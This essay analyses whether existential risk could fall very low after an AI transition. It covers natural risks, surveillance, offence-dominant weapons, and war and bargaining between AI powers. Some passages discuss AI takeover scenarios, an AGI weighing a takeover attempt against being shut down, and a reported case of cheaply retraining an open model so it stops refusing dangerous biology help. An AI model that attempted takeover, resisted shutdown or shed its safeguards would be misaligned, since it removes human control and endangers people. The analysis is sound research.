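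Correlation between the premises can change the result a lot. If the first premise is 75% likely and each of the others is 95% likely given those before it, the whole argument has a 31% chance of being right. For the five premises on falling risk alone, the same assumptions give 61%, compared with 24% if the premises are independent and each is 75% likely. Some premises may also make others less likely. A more capable aligned AI can better remove other risks, but a bad actor also stands to gain more by seizing it.

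The difference between 24% and 61% matters less than how low the risk would be if the premises held. Going from 24% to 61% multiplies the expected value of the safe period by about two and a half, whereas a post-transition risk of 0.1% per century instead of one in ten million would divide that value by ten thousand.

### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three proposed ways out of the time of perils other than AI and rejects all of them as explanations for a large, early fall in risk.

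The first reason is that humanity might grow wiser. Sagan thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity, like a child growing up, will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why these virtues would grow quickly, or how they would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. If the world united, the leaders of a country with 5% of its people would have twenty times as many people to protect. The leaders of China or India, which each have more than 15%, would have less than seven times as many. Even if risk fell twentyfold, a 20% risk per century would drop only to 1%. Governments are also limited in how patient they can become, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

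The second reason risk might fall is wealth. Aschenbrenner's growth model extends the environmental Kuznets curve, a theory that countries first pollute more as they get richer and later pay to clean up. In the model, existential risk is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and the exponents measure how strongly each affects the risk. If both exponents equal 1, and consumption grows by 2% a year while safety grows by 3%, the risk halves about every seventy years, which would be fast enough for a good chance of long-term survival.

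Thorstad thinks the most serious risks come from new technology rather than consumption. He points out that technology raises output in both sectors, so the proofs may not hold if technology replaces consumption as the source of risk. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord opposes developing asteroid deflection now because the same technology could push an asteroid towards Earth. He considers this a greater risk than a natural impact because deflection has military and mining uses. Finally, the model describes what an ideal planner would do, but real countries underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

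The third is settling other planets. Thorstad accepts that this would protect people from natural disasters and perhaps from climate change, but Ord puts the risk this century at about one in ten thousand from natural disasters and one in a thousand from climate change. Removing both would lower Ord's total from about 16.7% to 16.6%. Like MacAskill, Thorstad doubts that distance would stop a superintelligence. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if nothing travels faster than light, a disaster in one star system would take years to reach another, giving people there time to prepare. But humans will not settle distant systems for many millennia, which is too late to make the perilous period short.

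None of this refutes the AI version of the argument. Thorstad explicitly leaves it out of the paper because he thinks it depends on conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to settle there. In a forum discussion, he said he was happy for readers to take him as leaving the question open. He added that arguments that reducing existential risk has astronomical value may then depend heavily on views about AI.

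AI could fix some of the weaknesses he identifies. Countries that do not trust one another to pay for safety could have AI systems enforce an agreement. AI workers could also do much more safety research than humans can, and a very rich society could spend some of its wealth on stability without lowering anyone's standard of living by much. But his point about dangerous safety technology applies to AI more than to anything else. Building an aligned superintelligence would be the largest safety project in history, and by Ord's estimates AI is also the largest source of risk.

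### The natural risks that remain

Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in ten thousand per century, is tiny compared with his total for this century. But if AI removed the other dangers, natural risk alone would limit humanity's expected future to about a million years. That future would be worth about 10,000v, where v is the value of one century, or a thousandth of what it would be worth at a risk of one in ten million per century. For a future on the scale Bostrom has in mind, AI would therefore also have to reduce natural risk by a factor of about a thousand.

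The fossil record supports a low figure, though not a precise one. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving so long would be about two in a billion. At 0.1% per century it would be about 14%, and at 0.01% about 82%. The record therefore makes 1% very hard to believe but gives only modest evidence against 0.1%. (It may be weaker evidence than it looks, since only a species that survived could consult it.)

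Technology could probably lower the natural risk further. As Finnveden and colleagues explain, asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years. A civilisation with nuclear power or enough stored energy could survive this if it could also feed its people. Asteroids large enough to melt the Earth's surface are far rarer. Deflecting asteroids would also help, provided that nobody could use the same technology as a weapon. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, which leaves plenty of time to reach other stars.

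### The cost in freedom

Permanent enforcement requires someone or something to keep watching for violations. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme case of a loyal AI assigned to every person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match one human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so after ten years the annual cost might be between about $2 trillion and $117 trillion. Cost will therefore probably not prevent total surveillance for long. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that much less surveillance would be enough, since the enforcing institution would mainly have to look for extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel.

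MacAskill argues that after AGI most new beings will probably be AIs, whose preferences their designers can choose, and that parents or governments may be able to choose the preferences of biological children as well. A dictator could then fill the world with citizens who sincerely loved the regime and would never rebel, and so might not need surveillance. Such a world might have almost no risk of extinction and still be an existential catastrophe.

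Under Thorstad's formula, halving the value of every century while cutting the risk to a tenth makes the safe period about five times as valuable, so someone who counts only expected value might accept harsh controls. A government could use that reasoning to justify almost any restriction, and nobody could test its claim that the restriction had prevented a catastrophe. Bernard asks at what point people would find the trade unacceptable but offers no answer. Constantly resetting and testing the AI systems that enforce the controls could also be a serious wrong, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, if those systems have experiences that matter morally.

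They suggest that a good institution might resist all changes except those that people endorse, such as changes that come from democratic votes or moral reflection. In another essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends keeping options open by preventing autocracy after AGI and delaying decisions that could force civilisation onto one path. He warns that some of his proposals may conflict with reducing existential risk.

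A ban that voters can repeal shows how this conflict could arise. Suppose voters have a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of repealing a ban on a catastrophic weapon, and repeal has a one-in-ten chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Together, these add a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century, as much as Ord's estimate for all natural causes. People could protect that one ban permanently and leave everything else open to a vote, but they would have to decide permanently which weapons it covered.

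## Technologies that favour attack after the transition

Superintelligence would probably speed up research of every kind, including research that leads to weapons. If a new weapon made it much easier to end civilisation than to protect it, risk would stay high as long as people or AI systems could build the weapon and nobody could reliably stop them. Humanity could then get through the AI transition and still have a short future, and the third premise of the AI argument would fail.

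### What it means to favour attack

With an offence-dominant technology, causing a catastrophe is cheaper or easier than preventing one. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) expresses the balance as the ratio of what the defender has spent to the least an attacker must spend to expect a given degree of success. If a government has spent $100 million guarding a target and an attacker needs $300 million to break through, the ratio is one third and the defender has the advantage. If the attacker needs only $1 million, the ratio is 100.

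The ratio depends on what counts as a successful attack. A technology might make it easy to sink ships or crash banks without giving anyone a way to end civilisation, and only ending civilisation matters for existential risk. The ratio can also change as both sides spend more, so the same technology may favour attack at one level of spending and defence at another.

A technology can be very destructive without favouring attack. A hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, but building one takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce and fairly easy to guard. Fire favours the attacker, because anyone can start one for nothing and protecting against it is expensive. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. But no single fire can kill everyone. A technology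 threatens humanity's survival when it is as destructive as a hydrogen bomb and as cheap to use as fire.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

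His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a weapon. Suppose it had taken only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have closed physics departments, but somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. They could have confiscated glass, but fragments would have remained everywhere. Among billions of people, a few hundred would have wanted to destroy a city, and each of them could have done it.

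The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake.
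- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. That threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true in a world that suffered terrible disasters and always recovered. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

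He describes four types of vulnerability. In Type 1, individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track, for example, each Cold War superpower might have felt pressed to strike first. In Type 2b, many actors each do a little harm that adds up to a disaster, as would have happened if greenhouse gases warmed the planet several times more than they do. In Type 0, a technology has a hidden danger, and even cautious and cooperative people use it because they believe it is safe. Offence dominance is the central problem in Type 1 and part of the problem in Type 2a.

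Two of the four remedies Bostrom considers are restricting technological development and changing people's motives. He would count stopping all technological development as an existential catastrophe in itself. Slowing particular lines of research is more realistic, but would mostly just delay the danger. Changing motives would help when only a few states have a weapon of mass destruction, but very little when everyone does, which he calls Type 1 risk. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a future technology. If the number could lie anywhere between one and ten thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the supply of attackers would matter in only about 7.5% of cases.

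The remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Domestic surveillance does not stop one state from attacking another, so Type 2 vulnerabilities also require an authority that can compel states to cooperate. The system would have to exist before a discovery is made, because the first use might follow within hours or days. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could entrench a despot, and reaches no overall verdict on whether they would be worth having.

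The hypothesis is compatible with the AI argument. A singleton, or a treaty that AI systems enforce, would take the world out of the semi-anarchic condition. But aligning AI would not be enough by itself, because a world where well-behaved AI systems served eight billion people and two hundred governments would still have all three features of that condition.

### Nielsen's case against relying on alignment

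Nielsen calls a cheap and simple way for a small group to cause a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin", and he expects superintelligence to make such recipes easier to find. Knowledge of how the world works can be used for good or harm, and people cannot easily acquire the beneficial kind without the harmful kind. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and computing, but also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen therefore thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence confers, and that whether a human or the machine itself wields this power is secondary.

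Nielsen thinks that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would pose an existential risk, since it could help a doomsday cult. He therefore disagrees with the many people who dismiss the risk because they find it implausible that machines would escape human control. Developers would train their systems to refuse, but he doubts that every developer would do so or that the training would last. Armies, and idealists who want unrestricted access to the truth, would build systems without the same limits. He also cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues retrained an openly available model for only a few hundred dollars, after which it gave far more help with dangerous biology. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he observed that this kind of safety would have to hold for every superintelligent system ever built.

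Nielsen then argues that work on alignment may make matters worse. Researchers concerned about safety developed the technique that made ChatGPT polite, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique also made ChatGPT acceptable to customers and governments, and the product's success drew enormous investment into AI. In 2023 Nielsen was torn over this dilemma. By 2025 he had concluded that people who want to reduce the risk should almost always work on something else, such as governance or defences outside the AI companies, because the companies will pay for alignment anyway.

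Nielsen's claim that alignment is insufficient is much better supported than his claim that it is harmful. Training models to be polite helped to sell them, but somebody might have found another way to do that a few years later. If alignment work only brings superintelligence forward, it changes when people discover dangerous technologies but not which ones there are to discover. The harm would be less time to prepare defences, which Nielsen would have to weigh against the lower risk of a takeover by misaligned AI.

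The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world anyway, its goals matter more than anything else. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one of the things needed, and is already well supplied. He added that alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely even while speeding up progress towards one, though he called the issue very complicated.

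Judgements about how likely recipes for ruin are rest mostly on intuition. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen says that physicists and chemists tend to find them plausible and economists tend not to. He says the dispute is hard to settle because a danger that people can already describe in detail does not need a superintelligence to discover it, and because people who can describe one have good reason to keep quiet.

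### A thousand actors

Suppose that 1,000 actors, whether states, companies, small groups or AI systems, can each cause an existential catastrophe. Each does so with probability p in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that none does so in a century is (1 − p)^100,000, so the risk per century is about 100,000p when that number is small. For the risk to stay at or below 0.1%, p must be no more than one in 100 million a year. If each actor had a one-in-a-million chance a year, the risk would be about 9.5% per century.

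The table gives the highest annual probability per actor that would keep the post-transition risk at two different levels.

| Actors able to cause a catastrophe | For a risk of 0.1% per century | For a risk of one in ten million per century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |
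| 8 billion | 1 in 800 trillion | 1 in 8 quintillion |

Nobody could observe probabilities this small, but each is a product of larger ones. The risk per century is roughly

100 × n × a × b × c

where n is the number of actors with the capability, a is the chance that one of them tries in a given year, b is the chance that an attempt gets past the defences, and c is the chance that a successful attack turns into an existential catastrophe. If n is 1,000 and a is one in 10,000, the world faces ten attempts per century. To hold the risk at 0.1%, b × c must then be one in 10,000. If every attack that got through were final, the defences would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. If only one in a hundred were final, they could let through one in a hundred.

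Different measures lower each quantity. Controls on materials, equipment and powerful AI models lower n. Deterrence, screening, less bitter politics and AI systems that are not inclined to attack lower a. Surveillance, detectors and physical barriers lower b, while shelters, food reserves and distant settlements lower c. New technology can also raise these quantities. An AI that gives anyone the skills of an expert raises n, and one that helps attackers plan raises b.

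Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 people had access to a weapon of mass destruction and each tried to use it once in a century, defences could let through no more than one attempt in eight million to keep the century's risk of mass destruction to 0.1%.

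The requirement on p is less strict if the actors are not independent. If the 1,000 actors were copies of one AI that would either all attack or all refrain, they would count as a single actor, and p could be as high as one in 100,000 a year. So a world that relied on many copies of one well-tested system might be safer than one with many different systems, though an error in that system would affect every copy.

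### Pathogens, mirror life, distant weapons and physics

Engineered pathogens are the most familiar candidate. The economist Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used forecasts from the 2022 tournament to assess whether faster science would do more harm than good. The median domain expert put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%.

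The experts' medians imply an annual risk of about 0.35% between 2031 and 2050 and about 0.05% in the second half of the century. This clear peak is some evidence that people who know the field expect defences to catch up. The superforecasters' medians imply an almost level risk, about 0.06% and then 0.05%. Both groups' later figure comes to roughly 5% per century. A pathogen that killed 1% of humanity would be far from an existential catastrophe, but these forecasts do not suggest that the danger will disappear.

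Nobody has measured the balance between attack and defence for pathogens, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave the question to future work. Past attempts suggest that a lack of skill has protected the world more than a lack of intent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited more than 10,000 people, many of them well educated, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, killing dozens. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the difficulty of the biological research had been the main obstacle to biological weapons. AI could weaken that protection, and Nielsen fears that it would increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

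Mirror bacteria would be copies of ordinary bacteria built from mirror images of their molecules. Nobody has made one. Some scientists believe immune defences would fail to recognise them, so they might spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. In 2024, many of the researchers who had worked towards mirror life published a warning in *Science* and gave up the work. If these scientists are right, attack would have a strong advantage once the organisms were loose, because defenders would have to protect whole ecosystems. Until someone builds them, defence has the advantage, because few laboratories have the skills and the leading ones have agreed to stop. Their decision is encouraging, but it depended on a small community that could see the danger early.

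Weapons used between star systems are much more speculative. A one-tonne object moving at 90% of the speed of light would carry the energy of about 28,000 megatons of TNT, more than 1,800 times as much as the largest American nuclear test. Light from its launch would reach a target ten light-years away only about thirteen months before the object did. An object moving at a tenth of the speed of light would give the defenders ninety years of warning, but it would carry about 250 times less energy. Accelerating the faster object would take at least a sixth of humanity's current annual energy use. A small group could not supply that much energy, but a civilisation that captured a tiny part of a star's output easily could.

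Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a war between star systems. A planet cannot dodge an attack, but its people could spread out among many smaller habitats. An attacker who wanted to cause extinction would also have to destroy every settlement before any of them struck back. If ten systems each faced an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. Settlement therefore offers very good protection against weapons that destroy one system at a time. It could increase the danger from a weapon that copied itself and spread, because each settlement able to build one would be another possible source.

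Physics experiments could in principle destroy everything by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. In 1954 scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one. Physicists have since examined whether particle accelerators could create strange matter that converts the Earth into more of itself, or trigger the decay of empty space into a different state. They found the chance negligible, partly because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions than accelerators do for billions of years.

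An error in such an analysis is more likely than the disaster it rules out. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a trillion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously wrong, in which case the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand. The real risk is then about one in a million, ten times the total risk per century that is consistent with a billion-year future. If space could decay and somebody found a cheap way to trigger it, no defence would work afterwards and distance would give no lasting protection. Such a weapon would favour attack as strongly as any weapon could, though there is no evidence that it is possible.

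### How far defence could lower the risk

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between attack and defence often changes as both sides invest more. In their model of cyberattacks, a system has ten hidden flaws, which attackers and defenders look for at random. A flaw helps the attacker only if the defender has not found it. If each side finds two flaws, the attacker has 1.6 usable ones on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More investment thus helps the attacker at first and the defender in the end. Invasions work similarly, because a large enough defending army can cover the whole border. AI could act like a huge increase in investment by both sides, and if both sides' AI tools tended to find the same flaws, that would help the defender further.

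The pattern depends on whether the defender can cover every point of attack. Missile defence probably can't, since interceptors miss and get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, about ten missiles get through when both sides launch 100, and about a hundred when both launch 1,000. Existential attacks are harder to defend against, because one success may be enough. If a system had 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each found 99% of them, the attacker would still have about ten that the defender had missed. A pathogen that got through one gap could also spread to places where the defences had worked.

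History is not much of a guide to whether future technologies will favour attack. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, because deaths in conflict show no long-run trend despite vast changes in technology. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that these deaths do not measure the balance. Countries may fight less because attack has become too dangerous for everyone, as many people believe happened with nuclear weapons.

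The cheap detectors and sterilisation that Shulman expects would work as layers of defence. If the world faces ten attempts per century and each of two independent layers misses 1% of them, the risk is 0.1% per century. With four such layers, it is one in ten million, so ordinary technology could in principle reach the very low figure. But an intelligent attacker would look for a weakness that all the layers share. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one, the risk would be about 1% per century, however many layers there were. Defences against adaptive attackers can plausibly bring the risk down to about 0.1%, and perhaps well below it, but a risk of one in ten million would require the layers to be independent to a degree that nobody could test.

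Several writers want people to develop defences before the weapons they protect against, because a weapon may be harmless in a world that has already prepared for it. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, promotes a version called d/acc. AI could speed up work on vaccines, detectors and secure software if people directed it there. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that technologies do not have a fixed balance and that defences can be destabilising, since a country with a good missile shield might feel safe to strike first. The post makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, where it finds some defensive work very promising. Bostrom's own reservation is more serious for the third premise. Building defences first gives people more time, but it does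 not help with a weapon that keeps its advantage even when all technology is mature.

The remaining option for such a weapon is to deny people access to it. This has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, which only nine states have more than seventy years after the first was built. Cutting the number of actors with access from 1,000 to ten divides the risk by a hundred if nothing else changes. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone else, so that nobody needed their own machine. But denying access depends on a physical bottleneck. If a weapon needed only common materials and the right instructions, the controls would have to apply to the AI systems that could work out those instructions. Nielsen expects such systems to become cheap, because AI consists mostly of ideas and computing costs keep falling.

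New dangers might also stop appearing once there is nothing left to discover. Superintelligence might discover everything quickly, which would concentrate the risk of discovery in a short period, much as the AI argument supposes. But the weapons already discovered would remain dangerous, because knowledge of how to build them would survive. Their risks add up, and most of the total comes from the most dangerous one. If nineteen technologies each carry a risk of one in ten million per century and another carries a risk of 0.1%, the total is about 0.1% per century.

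For that reason, the very low risk requires either that no technology strongly favours attack once defences are mature, or that some authority controls all those that do. Bostrom believes that effective policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but not the risk of accidents like those in physics. Nobody knows whether there is an undiscovered technology that would destroy civilisation by default. This uncertainty helps the AI argument, because even a small chance of a very low risk accounts for most of the safe period's expected value. Suppose the post-transition risk will be 1% per century if uncontrollable weapons exist and one in ten million if they do not. The safe period would then be worth more than it would be at a steady 0.1% unless the probability that the weapons exist were at least about 99.99%.

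## Conflict and changing values among many AI systems

A weapon that favours attack ends civilisation only if somebody uses it, and the number of possible users depends on how the AI transition ends. Forethought's account of permanent stability starts from a single institution that dominates the world. The transition could instead leave several states with powerful AI, or a large population of AI systems that work for different owners or for nobody. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat this situation as a research problem in its own right. They classify AI safety work by how many people give instructions and how many systems carry them out, and question whether it is enough to study one person directing one system.

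Discussions of such worlds often conflate two dangers. The powers might fight a catastrophic war, or their values might drift until nobody in charge wants what the founders wanted. Either could happen without the other. Two AI powers with fixed goals could threaten each other for a thousand years, and a peaceful federation could come to want things that its founders would have hated. War matters for the third premise of the AI argument because it would keep the risk per century high, while drift mainly affects whether people alive now can settle the future.

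### Why capable agents might still fight

War destroys resources, so two sides that could foresee its result would both be better off dividing what they are fighting over to match that result, without going to war. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other available outcome, and asks why intelligent agents would ever end up in one.

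Suppose two powers, A and B, dispute 100 units of resources. A would win a war with 60% probability, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A can expect 50 units from war and B can expect 30, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70.

Private information can make this range disappear. If A believes that it would win with 80% probability, it will demand at least 70 units. If B believes that A's chance is only 40%, B expects 50 units from fighting and will concede no more than 50. In general, no split satisfies both sides when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than the combined cost of war (here 20% of the prize). They could correct the error by revealing their strength, but each has a reason to bluff, and a secret flaw in an enemy's software loses its value once the enemy knows about it.

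*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this kind of bargaining model to war between humans and AGI and concludes that such errors are especially likely there. People find AI capabilities hard to measure and AI reasoning hard to understand, and humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same facts. Two AI powers that reason alike might misjudge each other less.

A second cause is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal, particularly when power is shifting. Suppose that A's research will raise its chance of winning from 60% to 90% next year, and that nearly all of the 100 units will arrive after that. Once the shift has happened, A can get 80 units by fighting, so B will never receive more than 20. If B attacks today, it can expect 30. A would promise B 35 units to prevent the attack, since A would keep 65 instead of the 50 it expects from war. But B attacks anyway, because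 it knows A will have no reason to honour the promise next year.

*Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states racing to build AGI could reach this point before anybody has succeeded, and might strike a rival's project pre-emptively. This makes the transition itself dangerous. Whether the danger continues depends on whether power keeps shifting. Sudden reversals should become rarer if technology eventually matures and every power has the same weapons, but they could continue for a very long time if the powers are expanding into space at different speeds.

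Even without a war, powers that cannot trust one another's promises have to keep paying for weapons. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that, according to standard theories of international relations, states fail to avoid conflict indefinitely mainly because they lack reliable ways to commit to peace. On those theories, wars recur even when both states would have preferred an agreement.

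The ability to commit can itself cause a war. If A and B each irrevocably commit to demanding 70 of the 100 units before learning of the other's commitment, they will fight even though each knows the other's strength exactly. An AI that could quickly make unbreakable commitments might have a strong incentive to commit first.

Finally, the losses of war might not deter some agents. An AI that enjoyed harming its rivals, or liked gambling with everything it had, could prefer war to any split. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) proves, for a model of humans and one AGI, that stable cooperation is impossible if the AGI loses nothing by attempting a takeover. Humans who expect the attempt will try to shut the system down first. Peace requires that the AGI expect to lose by fighting, which may be computationally very hard to check. The proof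 concerns an AGI that humans might still switch off, but the condition also matters between equals. A weapon that let one side disable the other with almost no losses of its own would shrink the range of splits that both prefer to war.

### How AI systems might avoid war

AI systems may have ways to avoid conflict that human governments lack. A government's promise depends on people whose thoughts nobody can inspect, but a rival could in principle inspect software. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Each program follows the rule "cooperate if the other program contains this same rule, and otherwise betray". Neither owner can gain by switching to a program that betrays, because the other program would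 detect the change and betray it too.

This helps AIs trust each other's promises but doesn't address private information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that earlier research on transparent programs had neglected this problem, and they add the option of disclosing information conditionally. An AI could commit to disclose its military strength only to a rival that made the same commitment. In the earlier example, A and B could then discover that A's true chance was 60% and agree on a split, without either having to reveal its information first.

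It is hard to prove that the inspected code is the code in charge. A could show B a peaceful program and connect a different one to its missiles. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the rivals could avoid this problem by designing and building the enforcing AI together, since each would have watched the construction. Each would also need to check that the other had no hidden weapons or computers outside the system, a problem of physical inspection that better AI does not automatically solve.

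States could also reach a settlement before the transition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project governed by a coalition of democratic countries, so that no single country controls superintelligence. The members would probably insist on checks and balances before they joined. A joint project would prevent a sudden shift in power between members, but not between members and outsiders, who might attack early because they expect the coalition to succeed.

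*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that a catastrophic failure of bargaining between AI systems is an existential risk that alignment does not remove, and that developers cannot safely rely on very capable systems to see the waste in war and avoid it. An AI that faithfully served one side would bargain for that side, and might commit it to a position that its leaders would never have approved if they had understood the consequences. The paper also argues that developers today are better placed to coordinate than their more far-sighted successors, either by making their separate systems compatible or by building a single one.

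The technical remedies seem strongest against broken promises, which cause trouble even between governments that want peace. They are weaker early in the transition, when they matter most. A developer that opens its systems to inspection during a race may give away its lead, and researchers cannot yet read an AI's goals reliably enough for an inspection to prove much. AI powers that survived the first decades might therefore keep the peace much better than the states that entered that period.

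### A world with two exits

A divided world can leave its condition by destroying itself or by reaching a settlement that lasts. Let w be the chance, in any year, of a terminal war, meaning one that ends in extinction or some other irreversible ruin, and let s be the chance of a durable settlement. If neither happens, the world enters the next year unchanged. The chance that war comes first is then

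w/(w + s)

and the average wait for one or the other is 1/(w + s) years. The earlier example of unsettled centuries followed the same rule. Here the probabilities are yearly, and the table adds the average wait.

| Yearly chance of terminal war | Yearly chance of settlement | Total chance of terminal war | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91 years |
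| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 500 years |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% | 909 years |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50 years |

The total risk depends only on the ratio between the yearly chances of war and settlement. Doubling the chance of settlement from 1% to 2% a year lowers the total from 9% to just under 5%, and so does halving the chance of war instead.

Without any chance of settlement, a yearly risk of 0.1% leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. In Thorstad's terms, the whole future would be worth about 9.5v, or nine and a half centuries of human life. Even a small chance of settlement can make the future worth far more. If the yearly chance of settlement, s, were only one in 100,000, the world would have about a 1% chance of settling before it destroyed itself. If settlement lowered the risk to one in ten million per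 century, that 1% chance would be worth nearly 100,000v. Continuing rivalry therefore does not defeat the AI argument unless a durable settlement is close to impossible.

The very low figure depends mostly on settlements being durable. Suppose that settlements last 10,000 years on average and that each breakdown returns the world to the old condition, with a 9% chance of terminal war before the next settlement. The risk is then about 0.09% per century. To get it down to one in ten million per century, a settlement would have to last about 90 million years on average. No human treaty has lasted more than a tiny fraction of that time, so the very low figure depends on enforcement by machines that do not change.

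Nobody knows w, and history provides little evidence about it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. The chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 46% if the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1%, and about 93% if it had been 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only two to one. A nuclear war would probably not have ended humanity, so w must have been lower than the chance of nuclear war, though future weapons might close that gap.

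Treating the chances of war and settlement as constant is also a simplification. War is probably most likely while power is shifting fast, which would concentrate the danger near the transition, as in the AI argument. Reaching a settlement could become easier as rivals learn to verify each other's systems, but harder after they spread between stars, where messages take years and nobody can inspect a distant shipyard on short notice.

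The model also leaves out the possibility that one side wins a war. If the yearly chance of a major war is 0.5%, and one in five such wars destroys everything while the rest produce a world ruler, then with s at 1% the chances are about 7% for destruction, 27% for conquest and 67% for a negotiated settlement. Conquest by a ruler who permanently imposed bad values would also be an existential catastrophe.

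### Takeover and competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson says that MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any departure from whatever values it happened to hold. Alternatively, in a stable universe, decentralised competition might select the values that spread best until they were the most common, regardless of who held them at the start.

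MacAskill argues that AI could lock in values because AI systems can copy themselves exactly and need not die. Hanson replies that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal, and software also changes a great deal. Hanson thinks only a very fast jump to superintelligence could let one power take over in the way lock-in requires, and he doubts that this will happen. He expects that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

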